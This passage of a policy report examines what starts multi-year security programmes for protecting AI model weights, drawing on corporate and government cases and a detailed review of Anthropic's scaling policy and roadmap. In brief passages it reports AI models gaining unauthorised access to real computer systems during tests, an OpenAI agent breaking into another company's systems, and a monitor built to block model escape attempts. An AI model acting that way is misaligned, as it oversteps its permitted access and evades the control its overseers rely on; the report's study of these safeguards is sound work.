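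The developer may also lose time deciding whether a model has reached the trigger. Anthropic found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected, and when it was unsure, it put the relevant safeguards in place as a precaution. That approach is sensible for a safeguard such as a filter, but executives may well hesitate to order a billion-dollar building on an ambiguous test result.

A developer could tie the start of construction to a forecast instead of a test, for example by promising to build once its forecasters see more than a 20 percent chance that a model will need the protection within three years. In the first set of invented probabilities in the discussion of need dates, the chance of needing it before January 2030 was 65 percent, so a developer using this rule in January 2027 would already have to build. However, the company makes its own forecast and knows that a high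 number would commit it to expensive construction. An outside forecaster would help, as would a simpler promise with fixed dates, though that promise would not adjust to later news.

### Tests for a multi-year security roadmap

A published plan can start long-lead work early only if someone can see whether the company is doing that work years before its results are needed. A document therefore has to pass four tests to count as a multi-year security roadmap.

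1. It has security milestones with dates, at least one of them more than a year after publication. A list of protections for a future capability threshold fails, however strict it is, if it has no dates.
2. It names long-lead items, such as a shielded building, a chip feature or an agreement with the government on vetting. "State-of-the-art security" doesn't name anything that a company could order or build.
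3. It assigns resources to those items, which may be money, staff, land or computers, so that they don't depend on what is left over each year.
4. The developer later reports which milestones it has met, missed or moved, and why.

The first test is the easiest to pass without doing much. A company might give a date for a useful study of isolated networks without giving one for the network itself. The fourth test allows for changes of plan, so a developer that moves a date and explains why still passes. But if the new date falls after the latest start date for the building, the plan has failed at its main purpose.

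Secrecy makes the tests harder to apply. The address of a secure site or a list of unfinished defences would help an attacker, which is partly why Anthropic leaves some details out of its public roadmap. All full-time employees and the board get the complete version. A developer could still publish the type of item and the date without the location, and let an outside auditor confirm the money and staff. If it does neither, outsiders can't conclude that it has no multi-year roadmap, only that it hasn't shown them one.

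## What else has started multi-year security programmes

Premise 5 includes the claim that only a written commitment will make AI developers start slow security work early. No AI developer has yet built SL5 security, so the best test of that claim is to look at what started other large security programmes.

### Redesigns after a break-in

In late 2009, intruders stole intellectual property from Google in an attack known as Operation Aurora. Walker (2022), Google's president of global affairs, said in a speech that the attack was attributed to the Chinese government, and admitted it showed that Google had been doing security wrong. The company had strong defences around its internal network, but an intruder who got past them had wide access to what was inside.

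Google responded with a redesign called BeyondCorp. Previously, a computer on the office network could reach internal services directly. Google now checks the user and the device at every request, whichever network the computer is on, and encrypts the traffic.

*Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) describes the work from inside Google. The company took years to give each of its computers a digital certificate and make the network check it, then several more years before an inventory of devices could determine what each computer was allowed to reach. Engineers built a restricted network beside the old one rather than tightening the old one gradually. They moved computers across after a program on each machine had recorded which of its connections the new rules would block. Once web applications worked through the new gateway, an automated process moved more than half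 of Google's computers within a year. Before building an isolated network, an AI developer could use the same kind of program to find out which research tools would fail on it.

Aurora may not have been the only reason for BeyondCorp. *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019) does not mention it, and the first reason it gives is productivity. By 2011 a growing number of employees were working from home or on the move, and the software that connected them to the office network got in their way. The paper also says that it took "several years just to get most of the basics in place", and that the team secured executives' support early and kept checking that it still had it. Peck and colleagues roughly estimated that the productivity gains easily outweighed the cost. Google is therefore a clear case of a long programme driven by a break-in and a management mandate,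 with no public deadline, but it was also easy to keep going because BeyondCorp made work more convenient, whereas an air gap makes it less so.

Microsoft had the same warning but did much less in response. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the security industry links one Chinese hacking group to Aurora, to a 2011 theft of secret keys from the security company RSA, and to a 2023 break-in at Microsoft. In the Microsoft break-in, the group read the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It forged login credentials with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and meant to retire in March 2021. Microsoft stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after a large outage, and did not prioritise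 automatic replacement.

The board, made up of US officials and industry experts, concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It found that every other major cloud provider had worked on this weakness after the earlier attacks. It also cited a 2002 email in which Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told all employees to choose security whenever it competed with new features, and said the company had "drifted away" from that principle. Gates's email was a written commitment, but it had no dates or milestones, and two decades later it had little influence on decisions about signing keys.

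Microsoft launched its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, about four months after it disclosed the theft. In January 2024 it disclosed another intrusion, by a group the US government had earlier tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In its report that March, the board urged Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a plan "with specific timelines" and hold senior officers to it. Microsoft expanded the programme in May with *Security above all else* (2024). Part of senior leaders' pay would now depend on security milestones, and progress would be reviewed weekly by top executives and quarterly by the directors. Many of the published goals were for 100 percent coverage of some protection, but had no dates.

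Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put the effort by then at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, or about 31,000 engineer-years. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025) counted 28 objectives at that point. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) said that, 32 months after the launch, three objectives had reached their target, three were close and twelve had made significant progress. If the total was still 28, the other ten had made less progress.

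Microsoft reported that phishing-resistant sign-in methods covered 99.97 percent of user-device pairs and that it had removed 1.4 million unused applications. These figures show which protections were installed but don't measure how many attacks they stopped. The programme also suggests that money and staff can shorten this sort of work only so far. It was unfinished after more than two and a half years, even though most of the work was software and Microsoft had tens of thousands of engineers available.

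### Fear of a competitor

OpenAI tightened its security in 2025 without any publicly known theft of its weights. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, which summarises a Financial Times report, says the work began in 2024 and sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another company's model. A person close to OpenAI's security team told the newspaper that the episode had "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous".

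The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that OpenAI began keeping internal systems offline unless somebody approved a connection, put biometric checks on doors, and limited employees to projects they had clearance for. The company also vetted staff more thoroughly. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that it also appointed a former security chief of the software company Palantir and added a retired US general to its board.

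These measures don't match the complaint very well. Distilling a model requires only its answers, which any customer can collect, while keeping systems offline protects against theft of the weights. OpenAI did add measures against distillation too, but the scare about copying seems to have made the company more careful about theft in general. This suggests that a developer can be moved to improve its security without a published promise.

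However, a company can make all the reported changes within months, including restricting access, installing door scanners and hiring a security chief. The reports, which rely largely on unnamed insiders, do not mention a shielded building or an order for new chips. This fits Ladish's expectation that commercial motives will not be enough to get developers to SL5.

### Government customers

A customer can require protection before any theft has occurred. In 2013 the CIA gave Amazon a contract, reportedly worth $600 million over up to ten years, to build a cloud for the US intelligence agencies. Amazon opened it in 2014 and in 2017 added a separate region for data classified as Secret. The Defense Department's rules for clouds that hold Secret data require infrastructure that is separate from the public cloud and the internet and is run by US citizens with security clearances. Other cloud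 companies have since built facilities that meet the same rules, because they could not otherwise bid for the work.

Amazon's classified cloud for government agencies is the closest precedent for an SL5 data centre, since it involved isolated networks, approved buildings and cleared staff. It took only about a year from contract to opening. But Amazon already knew how to build clouds, the government already had rules for rooms that hold classified information, and the agencies could sponsor staff for clearances. An AI developer working towards SL5 has an unfinished specification and no clearance sponsor for most of its employees, and it needs much more power and many more chips.

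Government customers also buy protection for their own data. An agency that wanted to use an AI model on secret documents could require the developer to put a copy of the weights in a classified cloud. The contract would protect that copy but not the cluster that trained the model, unless the agency also asked and paid for that.

Purchasing rules don't help much if they leave out the right protections. Microsoft was a major supplier to the US government when intruders read officials' email in 2023. The State Department noticed the intrusion because it had bought a more expensive licence that included extra logs. The Cyber Safety Review Board later recommended changes to the programme that approves cloud services for federal use and to NIST's catalogue of security controls. If NIST's drafts on AI data centres become purchasing requirements, their effect will likewise depend on whether they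 cover buildings, staff and suppliers.

### The timetable for post-quantum cryptography

The US government has set deadlines years in advance for replacing encryption that a large quantum computer could break. An executive order signed on 22 June 2026 requires federal agencies to replace the methods their most important systems use to agree on encryption keys by the end of 2030, and the methods those systems use to sign data by the end of 2031 (The Hacker News, 2026). The previous target, from a 2022 memorandum, was 2035. National security systems have a separate timetable.

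Unlike a bare promise to be secure by 2031, the order also sets early deadlines. Digital Watch's *US sets post-quantum cryptography deadlines for federal systems* explains that each agency had 30 days to name a person to lead its migration. The White House budget office had 90 days to issue guidance telling agencies to review their inventories of important systems and submit migration plans. An agency that did nothing would therefore have missed a deadline by late July 2026, more than four years before the main one.

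Suppliers are moving on a similar schedule. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) set a goal of moving critical products and services to the new cryptography by 2029, earlier than the company had planned. Microsoft explained the change by saying that spies may already be storing encrypted data to read later, so the order may not have caused it. But agencies could hardly meet their own deadlines unless the products they buy were ready first.

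It is too early to know whether the deadlines will work. A president can revoke an executive order, and a new presidential term begins in January 2029, before either date. Agencies also knew what to install, because NIST had already published the replacement algorithms. An equivalent order for SL5 would have to set a date for things that engineers have not finished designing, so it would be more sensible to start with one date for the specification and another for a pilot facility.

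### What AI laws require on weight security

California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, says the framework must describe, among other things, the developer's cybersecurity practices for preventing insiders or outsiders from altering or transferring unreleased weights. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, the developer must also "write, implement, and comply with" the framework. A developer that publishes a security measure and then ignores it therefore breaks the law.

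The statute lets the company choose its level of security. It does not mention top-tier states, and it sets no deadline for securing anything. The California State Assembly's analysis includes the theft of weights among "critical safety incidents", but under the law a theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company would therefore not have to report that an intelligence service had copied a model and studied it quietly, which is the kind of theft SL5 is meant to stop.

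The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed required developers to have reasonable safety protocols and cybersecurity protections, and barred them from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 is narrower and closer to California's. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

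Even the stronger wording would probably not have started SL5 work. To decide whether a company's security was reasonable, a court would look largely at what similar companies do, and none of them has SL5. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants a federal law that lets agencies begin formal standard-setting and enforce the resulting standards. An agency with that power could specify which attackers companies must defend against and by when, which a court applying a general duty of care is unlikely to do in advance.

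The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a forecast. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories of its safety and security chapter choose a security goal and specify which attackers it covers. These must include insiders, non-state outsiders and any other attackers the company expects. Signatories also estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have built so far, which is close to a need date. But the code does not require them to subtract a lead time and state when construction must begin. A company can also leave top-priority state operations out of its goal by judging that it does not expect them.

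### Before and after the harm

| Case | What set it off | Timing | Time taken | Resources | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's BeyondCorp | The Aurora theft, and staff working away from the office | After the harm | Several years for the basics | A company-wide team with executive backing | Employees work from any network |
| Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative | The 2023 email theft, then the board's report and a second intrusion | After the harm | 32 months by July 2026, and continuing | About 31,000 engineer-years by April 2025 | Three objectives at target |
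| OpenAI's 2025 tightening | DeepSeek's rival model | After alleged copying, before any known theft of weights | Months | No figure reported | Tighter access, vetting and isolation |
| Cloud for US intelligence agencies | A CIA contract | Before | About a year | A reported $600 million | In service from 2014 |
| Post-quantum migration | An executive order | Before a capable quantum computer exists | Four and a half to five and a half years allowed | A migration lead in each agency | Too early to judge |

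Both of the largest corporate programmes began after a theft. Microsoft could still limit the damage. Between 24 June and 3 July 2023 it revoked the stolen key, fixed the flaw that had made the key so powerful and replaced other keys. The intruders kept the emails they had already taken, but they could no longer use the key to read new ones. An AI developer cannot revoke stolen weights. If it discovered in January 2028 that a state had copied its best model, and began a three-year programme the same day, it would reach SL5 in January 2031, when the state would have had the model for at least three years.

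A theft also has to become known before it can start a security programme. Microsoft learned of the 2023 intrusion from a customer, and nine months later it still did not know how or when the group had got the key. Most of the top-level state attacks known to RAND's experts stayed secret.

An attack on one company can, however, prompt others to improve their security before they suffer a similar loss. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that cloud providers other than Microsoft, including Google, Amazon and Oracle, had taken the 2009 attacks as a reason to protect their identity systems. It described no law or public promise that made them do it. A well-publicised theft of one developer's weights might likewise push other developers to begin before they lost anything as valuable. The theft of an early model might do the same for the company that lost it, since its later models would be worth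 more. Both possibilities count against the word "nothing" in premise 5. Neither is a good basis for planning, because victims often keep quiet, as Walker said some other Aurora victims had, and because Microsoft had fourteen years of warning and still left the weakness in place.

### Whether a law or contract is also a commitment

The two programmes that clearly began before the harm both started with a written commitment. The intelligence cloud had a contract, and the post-quantum migration had an executive order that commits a government to dates years ahead. If documents like these count, premise 5 becomes the weaker but more believable claim that slow security work rarely starts before the harm unless somebody has put the requirement in writing and can penalise those who ignore it.

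This version no longer favours a developer's own published policy over a purchasing rule or a statute, which are roughly what Aschenbrenner, Ladish, and Harris and Harris wanted. It also describes only a tendency, and Amazon and Oracle seem to be exceptions. Five cases can't establish a general rule, especially when they were picked because they are well documented, since there would be little record of companies that started early and were never robbed.

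A definition of commitment that included every written approval, even a budget, would be too broad to be useful. Google's executives must have approved BeyondCorp in writing at some point, as no company spends years on a project without written approval. If that counted, every multi-year programme would involve a commitment, and pointing this out would not help anyone decide what to ask of AI developers. A useful definition would require that the document come before the harm, and that people who want to delay the work cannot quietly change it.

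A developer's policy only partly meets the second condition, because the company can rewrite it. Laws can help, since a company has more to lose by ignoring its framework when it is legally required to comply. In a California State Senate press release, the senator who introduced SB 53 wrote that it "codifies these voluntary commitments". Policies can also matter alongside other causes. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported costly new security work at OpenAI after its agents broke into another company's systems, at a time when OpenAI's framework also called for a pause.

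Making frameworks enforceable gives companies a reason to keep them vague. SB 53 lets developers choose their own wording, and a lawyer would usually recommend "we will maintain appropriate security" over "we will have an isolated training site by 2029". A developer that publishes the 2029 commitment may face a penalty if the power company is late, while the vaguer wording carries almost no such risk.

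## What Anthropic's framework has produced

Anthropic's framework is the best-documented test of whether a developer's own policy can get slow security work started. The company has published every version since September 2023, with a log of the changes. Since February 2026 it has also maintained the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated safety goals. Karnofsky, who led the drafting of the current version, has described how the earlier ones affected work inside the company. He works for Anthropic and was defending a change he had pushed for, so he had some reason to emphasize the old policy's faults.

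### The policy from 2023 to 2025

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training stronger models whenever its protections fell behind them. Under ASL-3, the next tier up at the time, criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights, and states could not steal them "without significant expense". Anthropic expected ASL-3 to become relevant within a year or two and to need substantial investment and planning. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, which was a form of long-range preparation for stopping work rather than for building anything.

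The policy also included a safety margin: Anthropic would set its warning thresholds low enough to allow a sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) before a model reached the dangerous level. A later version of the policy uses ninefold growth a year as an example of normal progress. At that pace, a sixfold increase takes about ten months (log 6 ÷ log 9 ≈ 0.82 years). If progress were twice as fast, at 81-fold a year, the margin would last about five months, which is long enough for a company to tighten its access rules but not to build a data centre. Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in October 2024 because nobody could yet measure one reliably.

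In version 2.0, from the same month, Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to require "roughly 5-10% of employees", counting people in "security-adjacent" work. RAND advised the lower end of that range for SL3. Anthropic gave no date for reaching this level, and its estimate covered only ASL-3. It could hardly have estimated the staff for ASL-4, since it had not yet decided what ASL-4 would require.

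Version 2.0 also narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to protect against. ASL-3 still covered states that used known techniques against many targets, but protection against states that targeted Anthropic specifically, for example with novel attacks or a recruited employee, was left to ASL-4. Anthropic reasoned that its further tests should confirm that ASL-3 models would not make such attackers much more dangerous.

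Alongside version 2.0, Anthropic published a non-binding list of the security controls it planned for ASL-3, many of which it already had. Staff would get temporary access to weights only with a colleague's approval, and researchers would have tools that did not access the weights directly. The security team would plant fake weights as bait for intruders and sweep offices for listening devices. A company can add all of these controls to its existing offices and data centres. The list does not include a new building, a special AI chip or an isolated research network.

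Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) came closest to a commitment to protect against state attackers. Anthropic expected to need ASL-4 for AI that could substantially help moderately resourced states develop weapons. It set ASL-4 security as the minimum for AI that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, and thought it might need more. ASL-4 security "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries". Anthropic promised to give the details in a later update as soon as feasible, and at the latest before it trained or deployed a model that reached the threshold.

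Anthropic could have met that deadline by publishing the specification the day before training began, leaving no time to build anything. The promise to pause was supposed to cover that case. The policy thus promised an outcome and a pause, but included no dated milestones or spending for ASL-4 in between.

### Twenty months to ASL-3

Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025, twenty months after the first policy. Karnofsky believed that the policy "galvanized a concerted effort" on security across the company. It made Anthropic build security capacity faster, pay more attention to model weights, and work much harder on limiting how fast data can leave its systems. He welcomed the extra capacity and thought the limits on outgoing data were a reasonable bet, but he worried that concentrating on a few impressive measures had drawn effort away from fixing the many small weaknesses that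 help every kind of attacker.

He also described confusion about what the company was aiming for. Some colleagues thought ASL-3 should stop even a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights. Others had a lower standard in mind, which Karnofsky thought Anthropic probably met even without the limits on outgoing data. Anthropic settled the question in version 2.2, in the month it activated ASL-3, by excluding "sophisticated" insiders, defined as anyone who has access to systems that process the weights or can ask for it. Karnofsky accepted the lower standard because he considered the higher one unrealistic in the time the company turned out to have, a more practical reason than the official one.

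The twenty months show roughly what a willing developer achieved with a written target. They are an imprecise measure of lead time because Anthropic had already started on some of the measures when it published the first version, and it had no need to finish before a model required them. The standard it reached involved no new buildings or purpose-made chips, and did not cover theft by determined states or by the employees best placed to steal the weights. Security against a top-priority state operation would presumably take longer, which is consistent with premise 2, the claim that such protections take years.

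### Why ASL-4 preparation lost its urgency

The same policy had much less effect on ASL-4. Karnofsky recalled that the urgency of the ASL-3 effort had gone, because the goals now seemed "daunting and abstract". He thought the company could either try "Hail Marys", which might produce very strong protection but would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security gradually and hope that slow AI progress or a pause imposed by regulators would delay the need to meet the requirements.

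Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the ASL-4 capability thresholds within two years. Karnofsky knew of no plausible way to be secure against state programmes by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be much the same.

This casts some doubt on premise 5, that a written commitment will make developers start. Anthropic had promised in writing to stop training if it was not ready. Karnofsky's account suggests that the penalty was too large to be believable, so people hoped the question would never come up.

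A second explanation is more favorable to commitments. ASL-3 came with controls that a manager could assign to a team, whereas ASL-4 came with a sentence about state attackers and a promise of more information, and set no deadline for choosing a site. If that was the main problem, the episode is evidence against distant promises of an outcome, but it doesn't show whether dated milestones would have worked. Both explanations are probably partly right. Karnofsky started pushing for a new policy in February 2025, a year before Anthropic adopted it, and having a senior adviser on the policy who wanted the requirement gone can't have helped ASL-4 preparation.

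The promise to stop also affected Anthropic's forecasts of when it would need stronger security. If the company had declared that a model had crossed an ASL-4 threshold, it would have had to pause or slow down, with severe damage to the business and, in Karnofsky's view, little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models fell short of the threshold and that the protections were on track. He did not think anyone had made an unreasonable call. Still, a company in that position is likely to be late in recognising when it will need stronger security, and it needs to recognise this early if the security takes a long time to build.

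His account is one person's recollection. It gives no budgets or staff numbers, and nobody outside the company can check it. But it includes admissions that reflect poorly on Anthropic, such as the hope of being let off, which makes it more believable than a purely flattering account.

### What Anthropic still promises by itself

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed security against states from the company's own obligations in February. In its announcement, Anthropic said that the protections for higher tiers might be impossible without collective action, and cited RAND's 2024 conclusion that SL5 was not currently possible. The company added that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to make them easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the point of the policy.

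Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps this division. It makes recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Capability | What Anthropic plans by itself | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic scientific training make weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
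| Replacing the scarce experts needed to design new weapons of that kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of use | Security roughly at SL4, depending on the strongest plausible attacker |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up research | Complete research projects on extreme security; keep and analyse records of all critical AI development | Security roughly at SL4, again depending on the attacker, plus protection against insiders with the highest access |

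Automated research is the capability most likely to attract a top-priority state operation. Anthropic's plan for protecting models with this capability from theft consists mainly of research projects meant to explore "unprecedented levels of security against the world's best-resourced attackers". The company could finish every project on time, and a leading intelligence service could still steal its model weights. Anthropic is open about this and says that it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

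Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will hold back until it can make a strong case that the danger is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong protections, Anthropic will also hold back if necessary to match them. Both promises take effect when the model is finished or nearly finished, which is too late to start a building that takes three years to construct.

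Anthropic has made another promise that could matter sooner. If a competitor introduces a markedly better protection that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay any models. If another developer opened a shielded, isolated site, Anthropic might therefore have to try to build one too. That obligation would begin only after the other site opened, and Anthropic would still need the full construction time.

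### The roadmap's security goals in 2026

Anthropic calls the roadmap's contents "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress" and says they are not hard commitments. It tries not to weaken a goal merely because it can't meet it. Under the policy, it must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers changes to the roadmap and any missed goals.

The goal closest to SL5 began as a promise to launch "moonshot R&D" projects on security. By 2 April, Anthropic had chosen and started two. One was a mock research environment, built to find out how the company's work would run under extreme security. The other, then called provable inference, was a way to check that a model's answers come from the intended weights. That check helps against tampering more than theft, so of the two, only the mock environment was relevant to long-lead work. Its first phase was due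 on 15 May.

On 5 May, ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months, to 30 September. The company wanted staff to work instead on "Leveling up across the board", a long list of improvements to everyday security due by 1 July 2027, because it judged that faster progress there would do more for safety. It also said early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

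That doubt is evidence for premise 2, and it comes from a company that had started to look at the problem in its own systems. Most people who give long lead times for SL5 are outside advisers or are urging governments to act. Anthropic had its own motive for concluding that isolation would take too long, since that also excused it from trying. But it kept the project going, hoping for a firmer answer.

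The broader goal was benefiting from a company-wide security drive. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the security team began the drive in early April, and it took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused most new features, and rotated some researchers into security and safeguards. Each team had to meet exit criteria before returning to its old job, and most had met them by early summer. The results included fewer accounts with standing access to model weights, computing clusters that block outgoing traffic by default, and internal services that check each other's identity before they communicate.

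Anthropic says its security team prompted the drive, not a deadline. The team had concluded that Mythos, a new Claude model, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, that the old ways of monitoring access no longer worked for the AI agents inside the company, and that new infrastructure was growing faster than its defences. The roadmap may have helped people choose what to fix, because it already listed improvements. Still, Anthropic started a large and costly security effort before any reported theft of its weights and more than a year before its own published date. Premise 4, that developers will not start unprompted, looks wrong for work of this kind.

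However, the drive consisted of work that a company can finish in months, and it took people away from the project that would take years. Anthropic's choice was defensible, because an isolated site planned for 2029 does not protect a cluster that an intruder can enter today, and RAND generally recommends getting the lower levels working before paying for the higher ones. But the same argument will be available every year, because any large company always has urgent weaknesses to fix. A slow project whose staff can be reassigned can be postponed each time without anyone deciding to cancel it.

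The security team got more urgent work in the summer. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests at an outside evaluator. It paused some tests and training, built a monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen, and moved its riskiest internal cybersecurity tests into stronger isolation. Anthropic had begun to worry about its models escaping, in addition to spies getting in. An isolated network would help with both problems, so it may be easier to justify inside the company.

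### What the October update reported

On 19 October, nineteen days after the revised deadline, Anthropic announced that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the mock-environment goal. It had built a prototype of its main workflows and infrastructure under extreme security, and had looked at the longest-lead-time systems it would have to change before it could work behind an air gap. It had spent most of the effort running real workloads in prototype environments to find out how much productivity would fall. It had also listed the controls it would need and begun implementing them.

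This is the clearest case of a public goal leading a developer to do long-range security work. About eight months after promising to launch this work, Anthropic had a working prototype and a study of the slowest parts. The productivity tests also address a question that the SL5 Task Force wants to answer. But the public log doesn't list the slow systems, give lead times for any of them or quantify the lost productivity, so other developers can learn little from it beyond the fact that the exercise is possible.

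Anthropic also wrote that it "did not focus on commensurate physical security controls, in favor of other work". Physical controls account for much of the lead time, and the prototype provided little evidence about whether Anthropic could have them ready in time.

On the same day, Anthropic added data-centre physical security and platform security to its broad hardening goal, explaining that both matter more as it builds its own data centres and runs more of its software on bare-metal servers. This may be the most important item in the log for lead times, because shielding and wide perimeters are so hard to add to a finished data centre that Anthropic is making, or failing to make, some of its SL5 decisions now. It is unclear from the public entry whether "physical security" means preparing a site to withstand attack by a state or only installing better locks and cameras.

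Anthropic plans to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". Isolating finished models is a smaller undertaking than isolating research, so this plan is not necessarily a reversal of its doubts in May. "Isolated" also may not mean air-gapped, since Anthropic uses the same word for the software sandboxes where it tests models.

After October, the list of current goals no longer included a moonshot project. Anthropic had finished the prototype and named the next steps, but it gave no date for isolated inference or the remaining controls. So the study of long-lead systems had not yet led to a dated public goal for changing any of them.

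The list also includes a goal on automated testing of Anthropic's safeguards, which the company met more than two months early. In May it had decided against setting a new dated goal on data retention, even though it was starting a major project on the subject, because it thought other internal processes would be "adequate forcing functions". Anthropic argues that public goals help get difficult work done, but it evidently doesn't think they are the only way to do so.

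### How the roadmap does on the four tests

Anthropic's results on the four tests for a multi-year security roadmap changed between May and October.

| Test | Version of 5 May 2026 | Version of 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security milestone more than a year ahead | Yes: the hardening goal, almost 14 months away | No: the same goal, now about eight months away |
| Named long-lead items | Partly: the mock secure research environment | Partly: data-centre physical security, and isolated inference without a date |
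| Resources assigned to them | No public figures, and people moved to other work | No public figures |
| Reported progress | Yes, with reasons for the changed date | Yes, including the neglect of physical controls |

The roadmap's main strength is its reporting. Between April and October Anthropic logged twelve updates, and it usually explained why it had changed or dropped a goal. Outsiders know that the isolation work was delayed, and why, only because Anthropic told them. However, Anthropic assesses its own work, and "broadly achieved" is a generous description of a project on extreme security that largely left out physical security.

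As of October, the public roadmap is a good one-year plan but not a multi-year one. Its weakest point is its horizon, which has shrunk. The last security date was 1 July 2027 in the spring and had not changed by the autumn. If Anthropic had added a later milestone each time it finished an earlier one, the roadmap would still have covered more than a year. None of its dated security goals falls in 2028 or 2029, when the SL5 Task Force hopes to make SL5 available.

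The unredacted version, which goes to staff, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company, may include details that Anthropic would leave out of the public one, such as a budget for a shielded hall or an order for special chips.

Outside checks don't yet fill the gap. The policy provides for a third-party review about once a year, but the reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its security is adequate. The policy requires outside experts to examine a Risk Report only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that can automate AI research. The trust can ask for a review sooner, and Anthropic has been trying out such reviews voluntarily. By the time a model can automate AI research, a reviewer who finds that nobody ordered the shielding can do little except record it.

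### A need date that may be months away

Anthropic considers it plausible that its AI could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams "as soon as early 2027". It expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by then. The main security goal is due on 1 July 2027, so if the most valuable model arrives in early 2027, the hardening work might still be unfinished.

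Anthropic has also become less sure of its risk assessments. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the security side of Anthropic's report, observed that the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less conviction, because its best tests could no longer measure improvement. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quoted the same doubt about a stronger model that Anthropic had no plan to release. An unreleased model is still worth stealing, perhaps more so, because a rival state has no legal way to try it.

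Early 2027 looks close under the policy's own definition of the threshold. Under version 3.4, the threshold is crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also crossed if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research, and looks set to accelerate further. METR's autumn estimate for Anthropic, about 1.9 times the earlier pace, is close to that doubling. The two measures differ because Anthropic compares the current pace with its fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much, but an estimate that high would still be unlikely if the company were far from its threshold.

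No one could have built an isolated data centre by early 2027 by following a roadmap first published in February 2026. If the early date is right, Anthropic was sensible to assign its staff to improvements they could finish within months.

"As soon as" gives the earliest date in a forecast, though, and the need may come later. If Anthropic's AI first automates research in 2029, a three-year programme begun in early 2026 would be ready by then. Even if it happens in 2027, a site that opens in 2030 could still protect later models. Anthropic has published dated goals for the quick hardening that covers the early date, but not for the slower construction that would cover later ones.

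Government help is another long-lead item with no public date. In October Anthropic added two policy goals: a proposal on outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, due on 15 December 2026, and a framework for controlling the pace of AI development, due on 15 January 2027. Neither summary mentions security clearances for staff, shielding technology or shared facilities. The framework on pace could still help indirectly, because developers would need SL5 later if a government slowed them all down.

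## What other developers' frameworks say about future security

Apart from Anthropic's, the strongest public models come from OpenAI and Google. Neither company's safety framework includes dates, budgets, staffing figures or building plans for future security measures. Both companies say how much protection they think more dangerous models will need, and OpenAI comes close to making the lead-time argument.

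Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this was still the newest version in late September. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a year older, but OpenAI was still applying its thresholds in September 2026.

Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have also published frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies, including these four, and lists measures against weight theft as a common element. That doesn't show which attackers the four companies expect to stop or how far ahead they plan. Google and OpenAI matter more for SL5 because a top-priority state operation would most likely target the best models.

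| Framework and threshold | Strongest attacker it covers | What the company does at the threshold | Preparation before the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: serious help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | Insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state ("Security Level 2+") | Applies the level, or judges its existing security adequate | A response plan when a model comes close |
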